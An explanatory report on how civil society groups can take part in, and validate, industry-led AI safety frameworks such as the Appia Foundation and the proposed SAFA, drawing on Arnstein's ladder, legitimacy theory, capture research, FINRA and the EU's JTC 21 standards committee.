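# Civil society and outside validation in industry-led AI safety frameworks

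## What multi-stakeholder validation is and why it is contested

In multi-stakeholder validation, people from outside the AI industry (rights groups, unions, universities, governments) check the safety rules that AI companies have written for themselves. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new source of such rules, the Appia Foundation. Its 13 initial members are all companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a consortium like this publishes criteria for assessing AI systems and asks a digital rights group to endorse them, the group first needs to know what it would be vouching for and whether its comments could still change the text.

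### Meeting the criteria and choosing them

A safety framework is a set of rules, tests or specifications, and it is industry-led when the companies it covers write or control it. A standard is a published requirement that others can apply. In an audit, an assessor examines a company or system against stated criteria and reports a finding. Certification adds the assessor's formal statement that the system meets those criteria. Validation is broader than auditing or certification because it includes judging whether the criteria require the right things.

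Nemko Digital, an assessment firm that supports the Appia Foundation, explains the appeal of assessment by comparing it to construction, where a building is up to code because a qualified person checked it, not because the architect had good intentions. The comparison is fair, but the inspector takes the code as given, so a building that fills with smoke can pass if the code doesn't cover smoke.

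This problem also arises in AI. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. One, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies treat the demographic diversity of generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. An auditor could measure that diversity accurately and certify it honestly without anyone having examined how the system affects jobs.

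A multi-stakeholder initiative is a standing body in which companies and civil society (organisations outside both government and business) jointly set or supervise rules, sometimes with governments. Scholars disagree about how far these groups must share control. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, accept any cooperation between at least two of three groups: governments, companies and civil society. *Multi-stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, a review of 293 articles on how these bodies work and what they achieve, uses a stricter definition, under which business and societal groups must have an equal opportunity to contribute to steering the initiative. A company consortium could meet the looser definition by admitting one charity, but it would have to share control to meet the stricter one.

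### Five points of entry

Outsiders can take part in a framework at five stages. The first is agenda-setting, when participants choose which harms and systems the framework will cover. During drafting, they settle the wording, tests and thresholds. At the decision stage, they vote the text through or block it. Once the rules exist, auditors or other checkers assess whether a particular system meets them. At the review stage, the parties revise the rules after an incident or on a timetable.

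The rights group in the example has arrived after the first three points have closed. It can still ask for a role in assessment or wait for the review, but the criteria are settled for now. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, observes in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* that developers typically consult the people AI systems affect only once the products exist. The early points may well matter most. A think-tank executive in Europe told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a law is drafted is potentially the most important, because it settles what the draft will look like. The remark was about legislation, but it applies at least as well to a voluntary framework, because no parliament can reopen the draft.

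### What each party wants

Companies want both legitimacy and information from outside validation. At the Appia launch, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs said that shared standards could give governments, businesses and the public greater confidence in advanced AI, and Mastercard's chief data officer hoped for faster adoption. Armilla AI, an insurance firm among the members, wants evidence that would let underwriters price AI risk. A developer can also learn from outsiders about harms that its own tests miss.

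Civil society groups want access first and then influence, which is harder to get. Between 2022 and 2025, ECNL worked with more than 300 individuals and groups to develop a framework for engagement. It sets three conditions: a purpose that goes beyond the developer's interests, an inclusive process that starts early enough to affect decisions, and a visible effect on the outcome. Some groups want regulation rather than a better voluntary scheme, and civil society participants at the UK AI Safety Summit used their access to call for it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives at a summit table where leaders pledged to test models before release. According to the institute, she welcomed the pledges but warned that a handful of private actors might entrench their dominance.

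Governments are short of expertise and time. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognize how little they know turn to those with more expertise, and in AI those are the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. A framework that industry has already written saves a ministry months of work.

These aims can conflict even when they are all sincere. A company gets much of its benefit as soon as the announcement names the rights group, but the group benefits only when the text or the company's conduct changes, which may happen much later or never.

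### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the usual tool for distinguishing real participation from participation in name only. It ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome, drawing on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. Arnstein called the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation, because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the participants. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism because people may hear and be heard, and in placation may advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, in which citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs, delegated power, in which they hold most of the seats, and citizen control, in which they run the programme outright.

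If an AI company seats four charities on a "safety council", briefs them on a finished framework and prints their names in the launch document, that is manipulation, a low rung on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Arnstein described an earlier form of it, citizen advisory committees in which officials advised the citizens rather than the other way around.

More examples fall on the middle rungs. A public comment period on a draft framework is consultation. The Linux Foundation says that Appia will form an advisory board for academia, government and civil society, and a board that can only advise is placation. Participation at this level can still change a system. ECNL reports that its pilot with Amsterdam brought residents into the design of "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, and that the system was changed as a result. ECNL does not mention any power for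 residents to stop the bikes.

As an example of a high level of participation, *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points to lasting relationships in which communities help decide whether a model should exist, as well as how developers build it. In a safety framework, the equivalent would be enough votes to block the adoption of a weak release test.

One of Arnstein's cases explains why consultation often disappoints even when the organisers mean well. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing their options and had guessed that a small request might succeed. Arnstein suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A rights group that comments on a list of tests chosen by a consortium is in much the same position.

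Arnstein acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that a real-world ladder might have 150 rungs. She also noted that the ladder leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable citizens' group. For AI safety, the ladder is also limited because it measures only power, and a committee that rights groups control could still adopt a test that fails to detect a dangerous system.

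### Who took part, and whether it works

Political scientists deal with that gap by splitting legitimacy in two. Input legitimacy depends on how a body made its rules and who took part. Output legitimacy depends on whether the rules solve the problem. Mena and Palazzo took the distinction from the study of democratic states and worked out criteria for private bodies, which have no elections to fall back on. Applied to an AI safety framework, their seven criteria come out roughly like this:

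| | Criterion | Question for an AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inclusion | Do the people whose lives these systems change have a place in the process? |
| Input | Procedural fairness | Can a member with little money or technical staff alter a decision? |
| Input | Consensual orientation | Do members ever change position because of an argument? |
| Input | Transparency | Can outsiders find out how the body reached its decisions? |
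| Output | Coverage | How many of the relevant companies have signed up? |
| Output | Efficacy | Would a company that obeyed the rules prevent the harm? |
| Output | Enforcement | Does anyone check compliance and act on a breach? |

Efficacy and enforcement correspond to the earlier distinction between having the right criteria and meeting them. Inclusion is harder to judge than it looks, because a long membership list can still leave out the people who matter. Mena and Palazzo give the example of the EU Water Initiative, which worked on water supply in sub-Saharan Africa but had many European participants and too few African ones.

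A body can have strong input legitimacy and weak output legitimacy, or the reverse. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues argue in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* that the two may conflict, because input legitimacy calls for a wide range of organisations whose interests differ. In a drafting committee, for example, each new member adds knowledge but is also one more party whose objection can delay or weaken the rule. Demanding rules can also reduce the number of companies covered, since they cost more to follow and companies join voluntary schemes only while the benefits seem to outweigh the costs.

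### Capture

Critics of industry-led rules are quick to allege capture, meaning that the companies have steered a rule-making or checking body towards their own interests. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people make this charge too quickly. They define capture as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, because of the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

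An industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because companies can also gain from a mistake, a coincidence or a good rule. Carpenter and Moss describe an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter is a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, and no direct evidence of what the commission later did, although scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof will miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common error.

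They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new regime. It is weak if the industry has reduced the benefit of the rules but the public still gains from having them. A rights group that suspects weak capture has a reason to stay and push for improvements, while one that suspects strong capture has a reason to leave.

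The definition has to be adjusted for private frameworks. The industry already writes the rules, so the risk is that it captures the auditors, standards committees, advisory boards and civil society members who check them. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, also suggests reading the public interest from statutes, but a voluntary framework may have no statute behind it. The nearest substitute is a statement of purpose that all parties agree on before drafting begins. Without one, it is very hard to show later that the framework shifted from its original purpose.

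Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of channels through which companies might exert such influence in AI and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) in 13. Academic capture, where company money and computing power shape what researchers study, came up in ten, and information management, the withholding or selective release of facts about AI systems, in nine. Media capture and deference to technical or social status each came up in seven.

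Interviewees cited voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as an example of agenda-setting, because a published framework becomes the starting point for the law. They also thought private auditors and standards bodies were open to capture, partly because auditors and companies attend the same events.

The study is small, its sample was not random, and it concerns US policy before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees did not include current employees of the companies that develop such models, yet most did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none, and only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation to hold off competitors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms and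 call for the public to treat the matter as an emergency. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, though, these instances show only that companies had the means to capture policy. Proving capture also requires separate evidence that policy shifted and that industry helped cause the shift.

Definitions of capture differ on whether it requires intent. Wei and colleagues require a harmful outcome that results from industry influence, and they include cultural influence, which may work through friendships and shared assumptions that no company planned. Under their definition, an auditor who slowly comes to see things as the labs do could count as captured, though a definition that requires intent would exclude this case. The looser definition is more useful for designing a process, because rotating auditors works whether or not anyone is to blame, while the stricter one is better suited to public accusations.

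### Participation-washing

A captured advisory board gives soft advice, whereas in participation-washing the advice may be excellent but the company ignores it and takes credit for having asked. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against importing this habit from other fields. In urban planning, for instance, some cities began to require participation workshops before approving a project, and workshops became performances in which the experts disregarded what people told them. Making consultation compulsory may therefore not solve the problem.

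Sloane and colleagues sort participation into three kinds. Participation as work is the labour that people put into AI systems, often unpaid and without their knowledge, as when someone labels photographs to get past a website's security check. Participation as consultation is short and episodic, such as a workshop or a focus group. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership built on mutual benefit, and they doubt that a company selling AI products can manage it. Their paper is a critique and does not measure how common participation-washing is, but history gives their doubt some support. Participatory design began in the 1970s with Scandinavian workers who helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. According to *Power to the People* (2022), large US corporations adopted the method to improve products and save time and money, and their use of it was very unlikely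 to empower the people who took part.

Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials presented a funding proposal they had drawn up without the residents. They called 300 residents together and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, and a request to endorse "safe and trustworthy AI" is similar.

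### The case for industry-led rules

Companies have good arguments for drafting safety frameworks themselves. They know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and Wei and colleagues, despite their worries, call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where people from a cryptocurrency exchange offered real expertise on cybercrime while also making points that served the company. Excluding such people would mean losing their expertise too.

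Wei and colleagues concede that stakeholder engagement can also slow policy down, and say that researchers may need to find new methods for a field that moves this fast. Handing everything to a government agency would not get rid of special interests either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, all of whom could lobby a central regulator. It adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulation as a barrier to competitors, which fits with how rarely Wei's interviewees raised that worry. This does not address the interviewees' larger worry about rules that are too weak.

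The last argument is that security prevents some evidence from being shared with everyone, because a detailed report on how testers got round a safeguard also shows others how to do it. This is a sound reason to limit who sees what during assessment. It is a much weaker reason to exclude outsiders from the agenda-setting, drafting and decision stages, which deal with what to test for and how strict to be. A company that cites security to keep a rights group out of those stages should give the group a more specific explanation.

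## Choosing who runs the framework

An invitation to take part is worth little if the companies can withdraw it, and whether they can depends on who runs the body that issues it. Companies can run that body alone, or they can share control with civil society, and perhaps with governments, so that no side can pass a rule by itself. Alternatively, an industry body can write and enforce the rules under a public regulator that can overrule it.

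| | Run by companies | Mixed control | Industry body under a public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | The member companies | Each group picks people for its own seats | Members elect the industry seats, independent people hold the rest, and the regulator may have a veto |
| Who funds it | The companies | Companies, foundations and governments, in shares the founders negotiate | The industry, through fees or a levy |
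| Who can change the rules | The members | A majority that has to include more than one group | The body proposes, and the regulator approves, rejects or rewrites |
| What speaks for it | It can start quickly, and its members know the technology | Companies can't outvote everyone else | Its rules bind the whole industry, and someone outside the industry can overrule it |

Companies run several AI bodies but rarely share control with outside groups. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include both companies and civil society groups, comes closest to mixed control. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives the most detailed recent outline of a mixed arrangement. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the specifications, while AI companies would pay for shared testing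 tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as a defence research institute paired with a civil rights nonprofit, would run the evaluations. Public interest organisations and allied governments would have reserved seats.

This arrangement is attractive because no company would pay the people who decide what "safe" means. But another funder would be hard to find, and Nguyen and colleagues don't name one.

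### How FINRA works

Most of the American debate has settled on the regulated version, with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the example. FINRA is a private nonprofit that polices US stockbrokers and is funded by their membership fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes.

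The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) differs from a trade association because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that because membership is compulsory and the rules have the force of law, US legal doctrine requires a government body to approve the rules before they take effect. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete from them, although it rarely does.

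Thomas thinks the threat of intervention is a large part of what keeps an industry body writing rules. A body under no pressure serves its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping. If it expects the regulator to step in, it would rather draft the rules itself. The federal regulator of the power grid has a weaker hold over the industry body it supervises, because it can order that body to propose a standard on a particular matter but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

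FINRA can fine or expel a member, and because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm can't keep operating as a non-member. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor has no material business relationship with a member firm but need not represent investors or anyone else, so a body could copy this majority and still have no consumer group on its board. Nguyen and colleagues also report concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

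Even with these safeguards, many critics consider FINRA lenient, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects their complaints. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It used public records to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, and FINRA had applied it to none. This doesn't prove that FINRA is too lenient, since SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities and one year is a short trial, but it gives no reason to expect that a copy without SEC oversight would be stricter.

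A public supervisor has drawbacks too. Thomas points out that the US president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, which exposes any supervisor to political control. The SEC also lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. But CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reports, amid a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI.

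### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google published a version in June. The idea gained much more attention on 14 July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, personally endorsed it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would answer to the US government. Companies would give it their most capable ("frontier") models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown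 if the dangers grew.

Independent experts, including Turing Award winners, would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. That list doesn't include rights groups, unions or consumer bodies.

Microsoft's chief executive was among those who quickly supported the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Within days, according to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

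The effort then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In a fuller Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

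The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

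No launch announcement from the three companies had been found by December 2026, so SAFA is best treated as a plan whose reported details come largely from anonymous sources.

According to 李's account of the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add resources, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

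The people discussed for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. Others on the list had not been formally approached.

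Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were under consideration as scientific advisers. Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well but would need careful conflict-of-interest rules, because METR might want SAFA's accreditation as an auditor and Christiano's board seat would be awkward under FINRA's test of independence. Barnes leads a civil society organisation in the broad sense, but the list includes no one from a union, a consumer body or a rights group.

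### What SAFA keeps from FINRA

SAFA's planners reportedly took FINRA as their model. Set beside it and Hassabis's July proposal, the September plan looks like this:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC, which approves rules and can rewrite them | The US government | None |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Independent majority | Not reported |
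| Who must take part | Every brokerage | Volunteers first, then every frontier developer selling in the US | Undecided |
| Funding | Member fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Checking | Monitors trading, licenses professionals | Tests models before release | Would accredit auditors; may or may not test models |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
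| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | None reported |

Like FINRA, SAFA would give industry a role in writing the rules and would have something like FINRA's licensing of professionals. It would not have SEC oversight, which affects more than one row of the table. Without a law behind it, SAFA can't make membership compulsory, so a company that dislikes a finding can leave. There is also no regulator to write a better rule if SAFA's own is weak. On present reports, then, SAFA is a company-run body that relies on the reputation of FINRA, a regulated one.

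The founders could fix part of this by contract, for instance by binding themselves to publish every failed test. They could also give outsiders a majority on the board without waiting for Congress. No report describes the board or mentions seats for civil society, so the founders' intentions are unknown. A rights group that wants a seat should ask before the founders sign a charter, because amending the charter afterwards will require their votes.

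### Appia and the Frontier Model Forum

The Appia Foundation, the Linux Foundation's consortium for assessment criteria, has no regulator over it either. Its 13 founders come from several parts of the AI business:

| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| AI models and platforms | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chip design | Arm |
| Industrial and telecoms equipment | Ericsson, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
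| Payments | Mastercard |
| Assessment and governance tools | Nemko, Naaia |
| Insurance | Armilla AI |

This is a wider range of interests than SAFA's three founders have. Mastercard and Siemens buy AI as well as build it, and an insurer loses money if the criteria miss a costly failure. Those members have reasons to want strict rules, at least for the risks they would bear, but none of them bears the loss when a system wrongly refuses someone a loan.

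According to Nemko Digital's *Industry Leaders Unite to Accelerate Trustworthy AI Adoption at Scale* (2026), Appia's specifications will be public, but its members write them in working groups open to all members. Nemko Digital said the white paper and detailed specifications would come out in August, two months after the launch, and urged companies to join while the criteria were still being developed. The planned advisory board of outsiders would have had to start work almost immediately to influence that first version.

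The choice of who runs the framework matters more because companies reuse each other's evidence. If a model developer shows that it meets the relevant criteria, its evidence passes to every company that builds on the model, so none of them has to repeat the work. The Linux Foundation says this reduces friction along the supply chain, but a gap in the criteria for the original model can also affect a hospital or bank that relies on the evidence. Meeting the specifications is a technical result and gives no legal status, though a buyer could still treat it as proof of safety.

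It is unconfirmed whether a civil society organisation has joined the founders since June, so a group considering an invitation should ask for the current member list and the working groups' voting rules.

The Frontier Model Forum is older and narrower. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it to work on frontier safety and industry standards, and like Appia it began with companies alone in charge. Three of the four founders are now planning SAFA. They want it to have more power to carry out its decisions, and perhaps a direct part in testing. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the forum was unimpressed and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

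### The competition objection

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them.

Cohere's charge has substance, although Cohere competes with the companies it accuses. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing. Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be covered in the first round, although they could be later if their models become capable enough. Thomas explains that in any such body this boundary determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established firms have an interest in drawing it to suit themselves. Thomas would have a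 public supervisor draw the boundary, but SAFA doesn't have one.

Cohere would be little better off under Thomas's own design, because foreign companies would have to obey the rules without a vote or a board seat, as they do in other American industries.

One of Thomas's two replies to such worries is that taking part costs very little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so it shouldn't keep out a serious new developer. That seems right for developers, but it works less well for a small company that deploys a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), because Thomas would make the deployer pay for testing. The proposal includes a public registry of cleared models to reduce duplicate testing.

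The other reply is that rivals will enforce the rules on each other. Each developer finds some rules easy to follow and others hard, so for any rule at least one member will want it enforced. This is plausible for enforcement among members, but it wouldn't protect an outside company from a rule that suits all the members and hurts that company, which is what Gomez fears.

A joint slowdown, which Hassabis wanted his body to be able to organise, would require competitors to agree to hold back their products, and that could expose them to antitrust liability. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination and suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. No report mentions such an exemption for SAFA. Without one, company lawyers may well limit the body to publishing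 standards and keep it out of the decisions that would matter most in an emergency.

Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration commits companies to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed. Cohere's willingness to cooperate with rivals fits Gomez's claim that the quarrel is over control.

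Calling SAFA a cartel is premature, since it has no rules yet and has excluded no one. The founders could answer most of the charge by letting people outside the three companies decide which models count as frontier.

### Moats and missing harms

Rights groups share the worry about competition and have others. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. In a paper she co-wrote in September 2026, Bogen warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper also argues that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

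Hassabis's proposal fits that description. The tests he listed could catch a model that helped someone write a computer virus but miss one that ranked job applicants by race. Nguyen and colleagues, writing from a national security perspective, similarly argue that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose a separate, protected budget for assessing effects on rights.

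The companies could fairly reply that a new body should start with a few severe dangers, because testing for those is hard enough and existing law already prohibits much discrimination. That is reasonable if the body's certificate lists the dangers it covers. If the body simply certifies a model as "safe", the company gets credit for tests that nobody ran. A narrow scope also makes it easier to leave rights groups off the board, on the grounds that they aren't experts in biological weapons, and then nobody on the board has much reason to propose widening the scope.

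Bogen doubts that outside testing can change what companies do unless other tools support it. The warning about capture applies to people as well as rules, since SAFA's staff, its advisers and the auditors it accredits will all come from the same small field of evaluators.

### Standards now or law later

The companies' best argument is that good legislation wasn't available. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, and the White House had asked the industry to go first. Earlier in 2026, Axios reports, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call. He also thought that open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous capabilities within 18 months.

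Early standards could also help a later law. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sets out what an evaluation should disclose, including which system the evaluators tested, what tools it had and how they checked the results. A regulator that started with several years of results in that form would be much better placed than one with none. OpenAI presents private standards as an addition to public institutions and calls for a stronger CAISI.

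Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, criticised the voluntary start, though he understood the pragmatic case for it. Bengio wanted a clear roadmap to a mandatory stage and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's version had a rough roadmap, in which testing would become compulsory once it worked, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that it worked. The reports on SAFA describe no such transition.

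That omission matters because early rules tend to last. Thomas gives this as a reason for developers to join a voluntary body, since members can shape norms that will probably survive once the law recognises them. It is an equally good reason for a rights group to join at the start and to distrust any promise that outsiders can come in later. The founders could make such a promise more believable by setting a date in the charter by which a public supervisor must approve the rules. If no supervisor exists by then, the charter could require a new vote on the rules, with civil society holding enough seats to block the result.

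## Filling the seats and paying for participation

A charter can reserve seats for civil society and still leave it with little influence. Much depends on which interests get the seats, who picks the people, who pays for their time and how long they stay. The best-documented example in AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), run by two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked them to write standards to support the EU's AI Act, and JTC 21 does that work. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in schools and workplaces, to manage risks and govern their data properly, but it leaves the technical detail to the standards. A separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.

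Once the Commission has approved a finished standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. JTC 21's standards will therefore have a legal effect that SAFA's or Appia's would lack, so who is on the committee matters a good deal.

### Which interests get a seat

Only national delegations can vote in JTC 21. Each country's standards body, such as Germany's DIN, has a "mirror committee" of members that agrees on the delegation's position at the European level. Experts in five working groups write most of the text. They try to reach consensus, and they represent only themselves and their employers.

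EU law also gives four organisations the right to take part without a vote. They are called Annex III organisations, after the part of a 2012 regulation that sets the criteria for them. The European Commission described their roles and funding in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. The grant figures are yearly averages for all standards work, not just AI.

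| Organisation | Interest | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | Chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads a task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions | €366,000 |

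An organisation without a vote can still have influence by chairing a working group, because the chair judges when the group has reached consensus. But the chair in this case is held by SBS, which represents businesses, some of which may sell AI themselves.

None of the four works mainly on fundamental rights. The categories date from a time when this kind of standard dealt with product safety, and the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part without Annex III status. Anyone copying a list of seats from an older scheme should check it against the harms the new framework is meant to prevent.

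### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the most detailed count in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom posts or conference profiles described as members.

Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, while most of the European companies had one.

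The list is incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number at more than 300, so the count may cover less than half of the committee. The researchers also couldn't confirm every membership claimed online. They saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to list themselves than others. That seems too confident, because consultants, for example, have an obvious reason to advertise a seat on the committee that writes the rules.

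The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, by contrast, cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a password-protected platform, and the reply omits how many people answered and whether consultants counted as independents.

That last detail could explain the disagreement, because business has a majority only if the consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list count as business. If they don't, 89 of the 143 people (62 per cent) come from outside business. No breakdown from 2026 has turned up that would resolve this.

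The Commission also argues that a large industry presence is reasonable because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. It told the researchers that civil society was clearly better represented than in standards work for other safety laws. Both points may be true, but a rights group still wouldn't know from them how many allies it would have among the participants.

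### Who picks the people

National standards bodies appoint most of JTC 21's experts, and a company can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch. An expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had "the same line manager".

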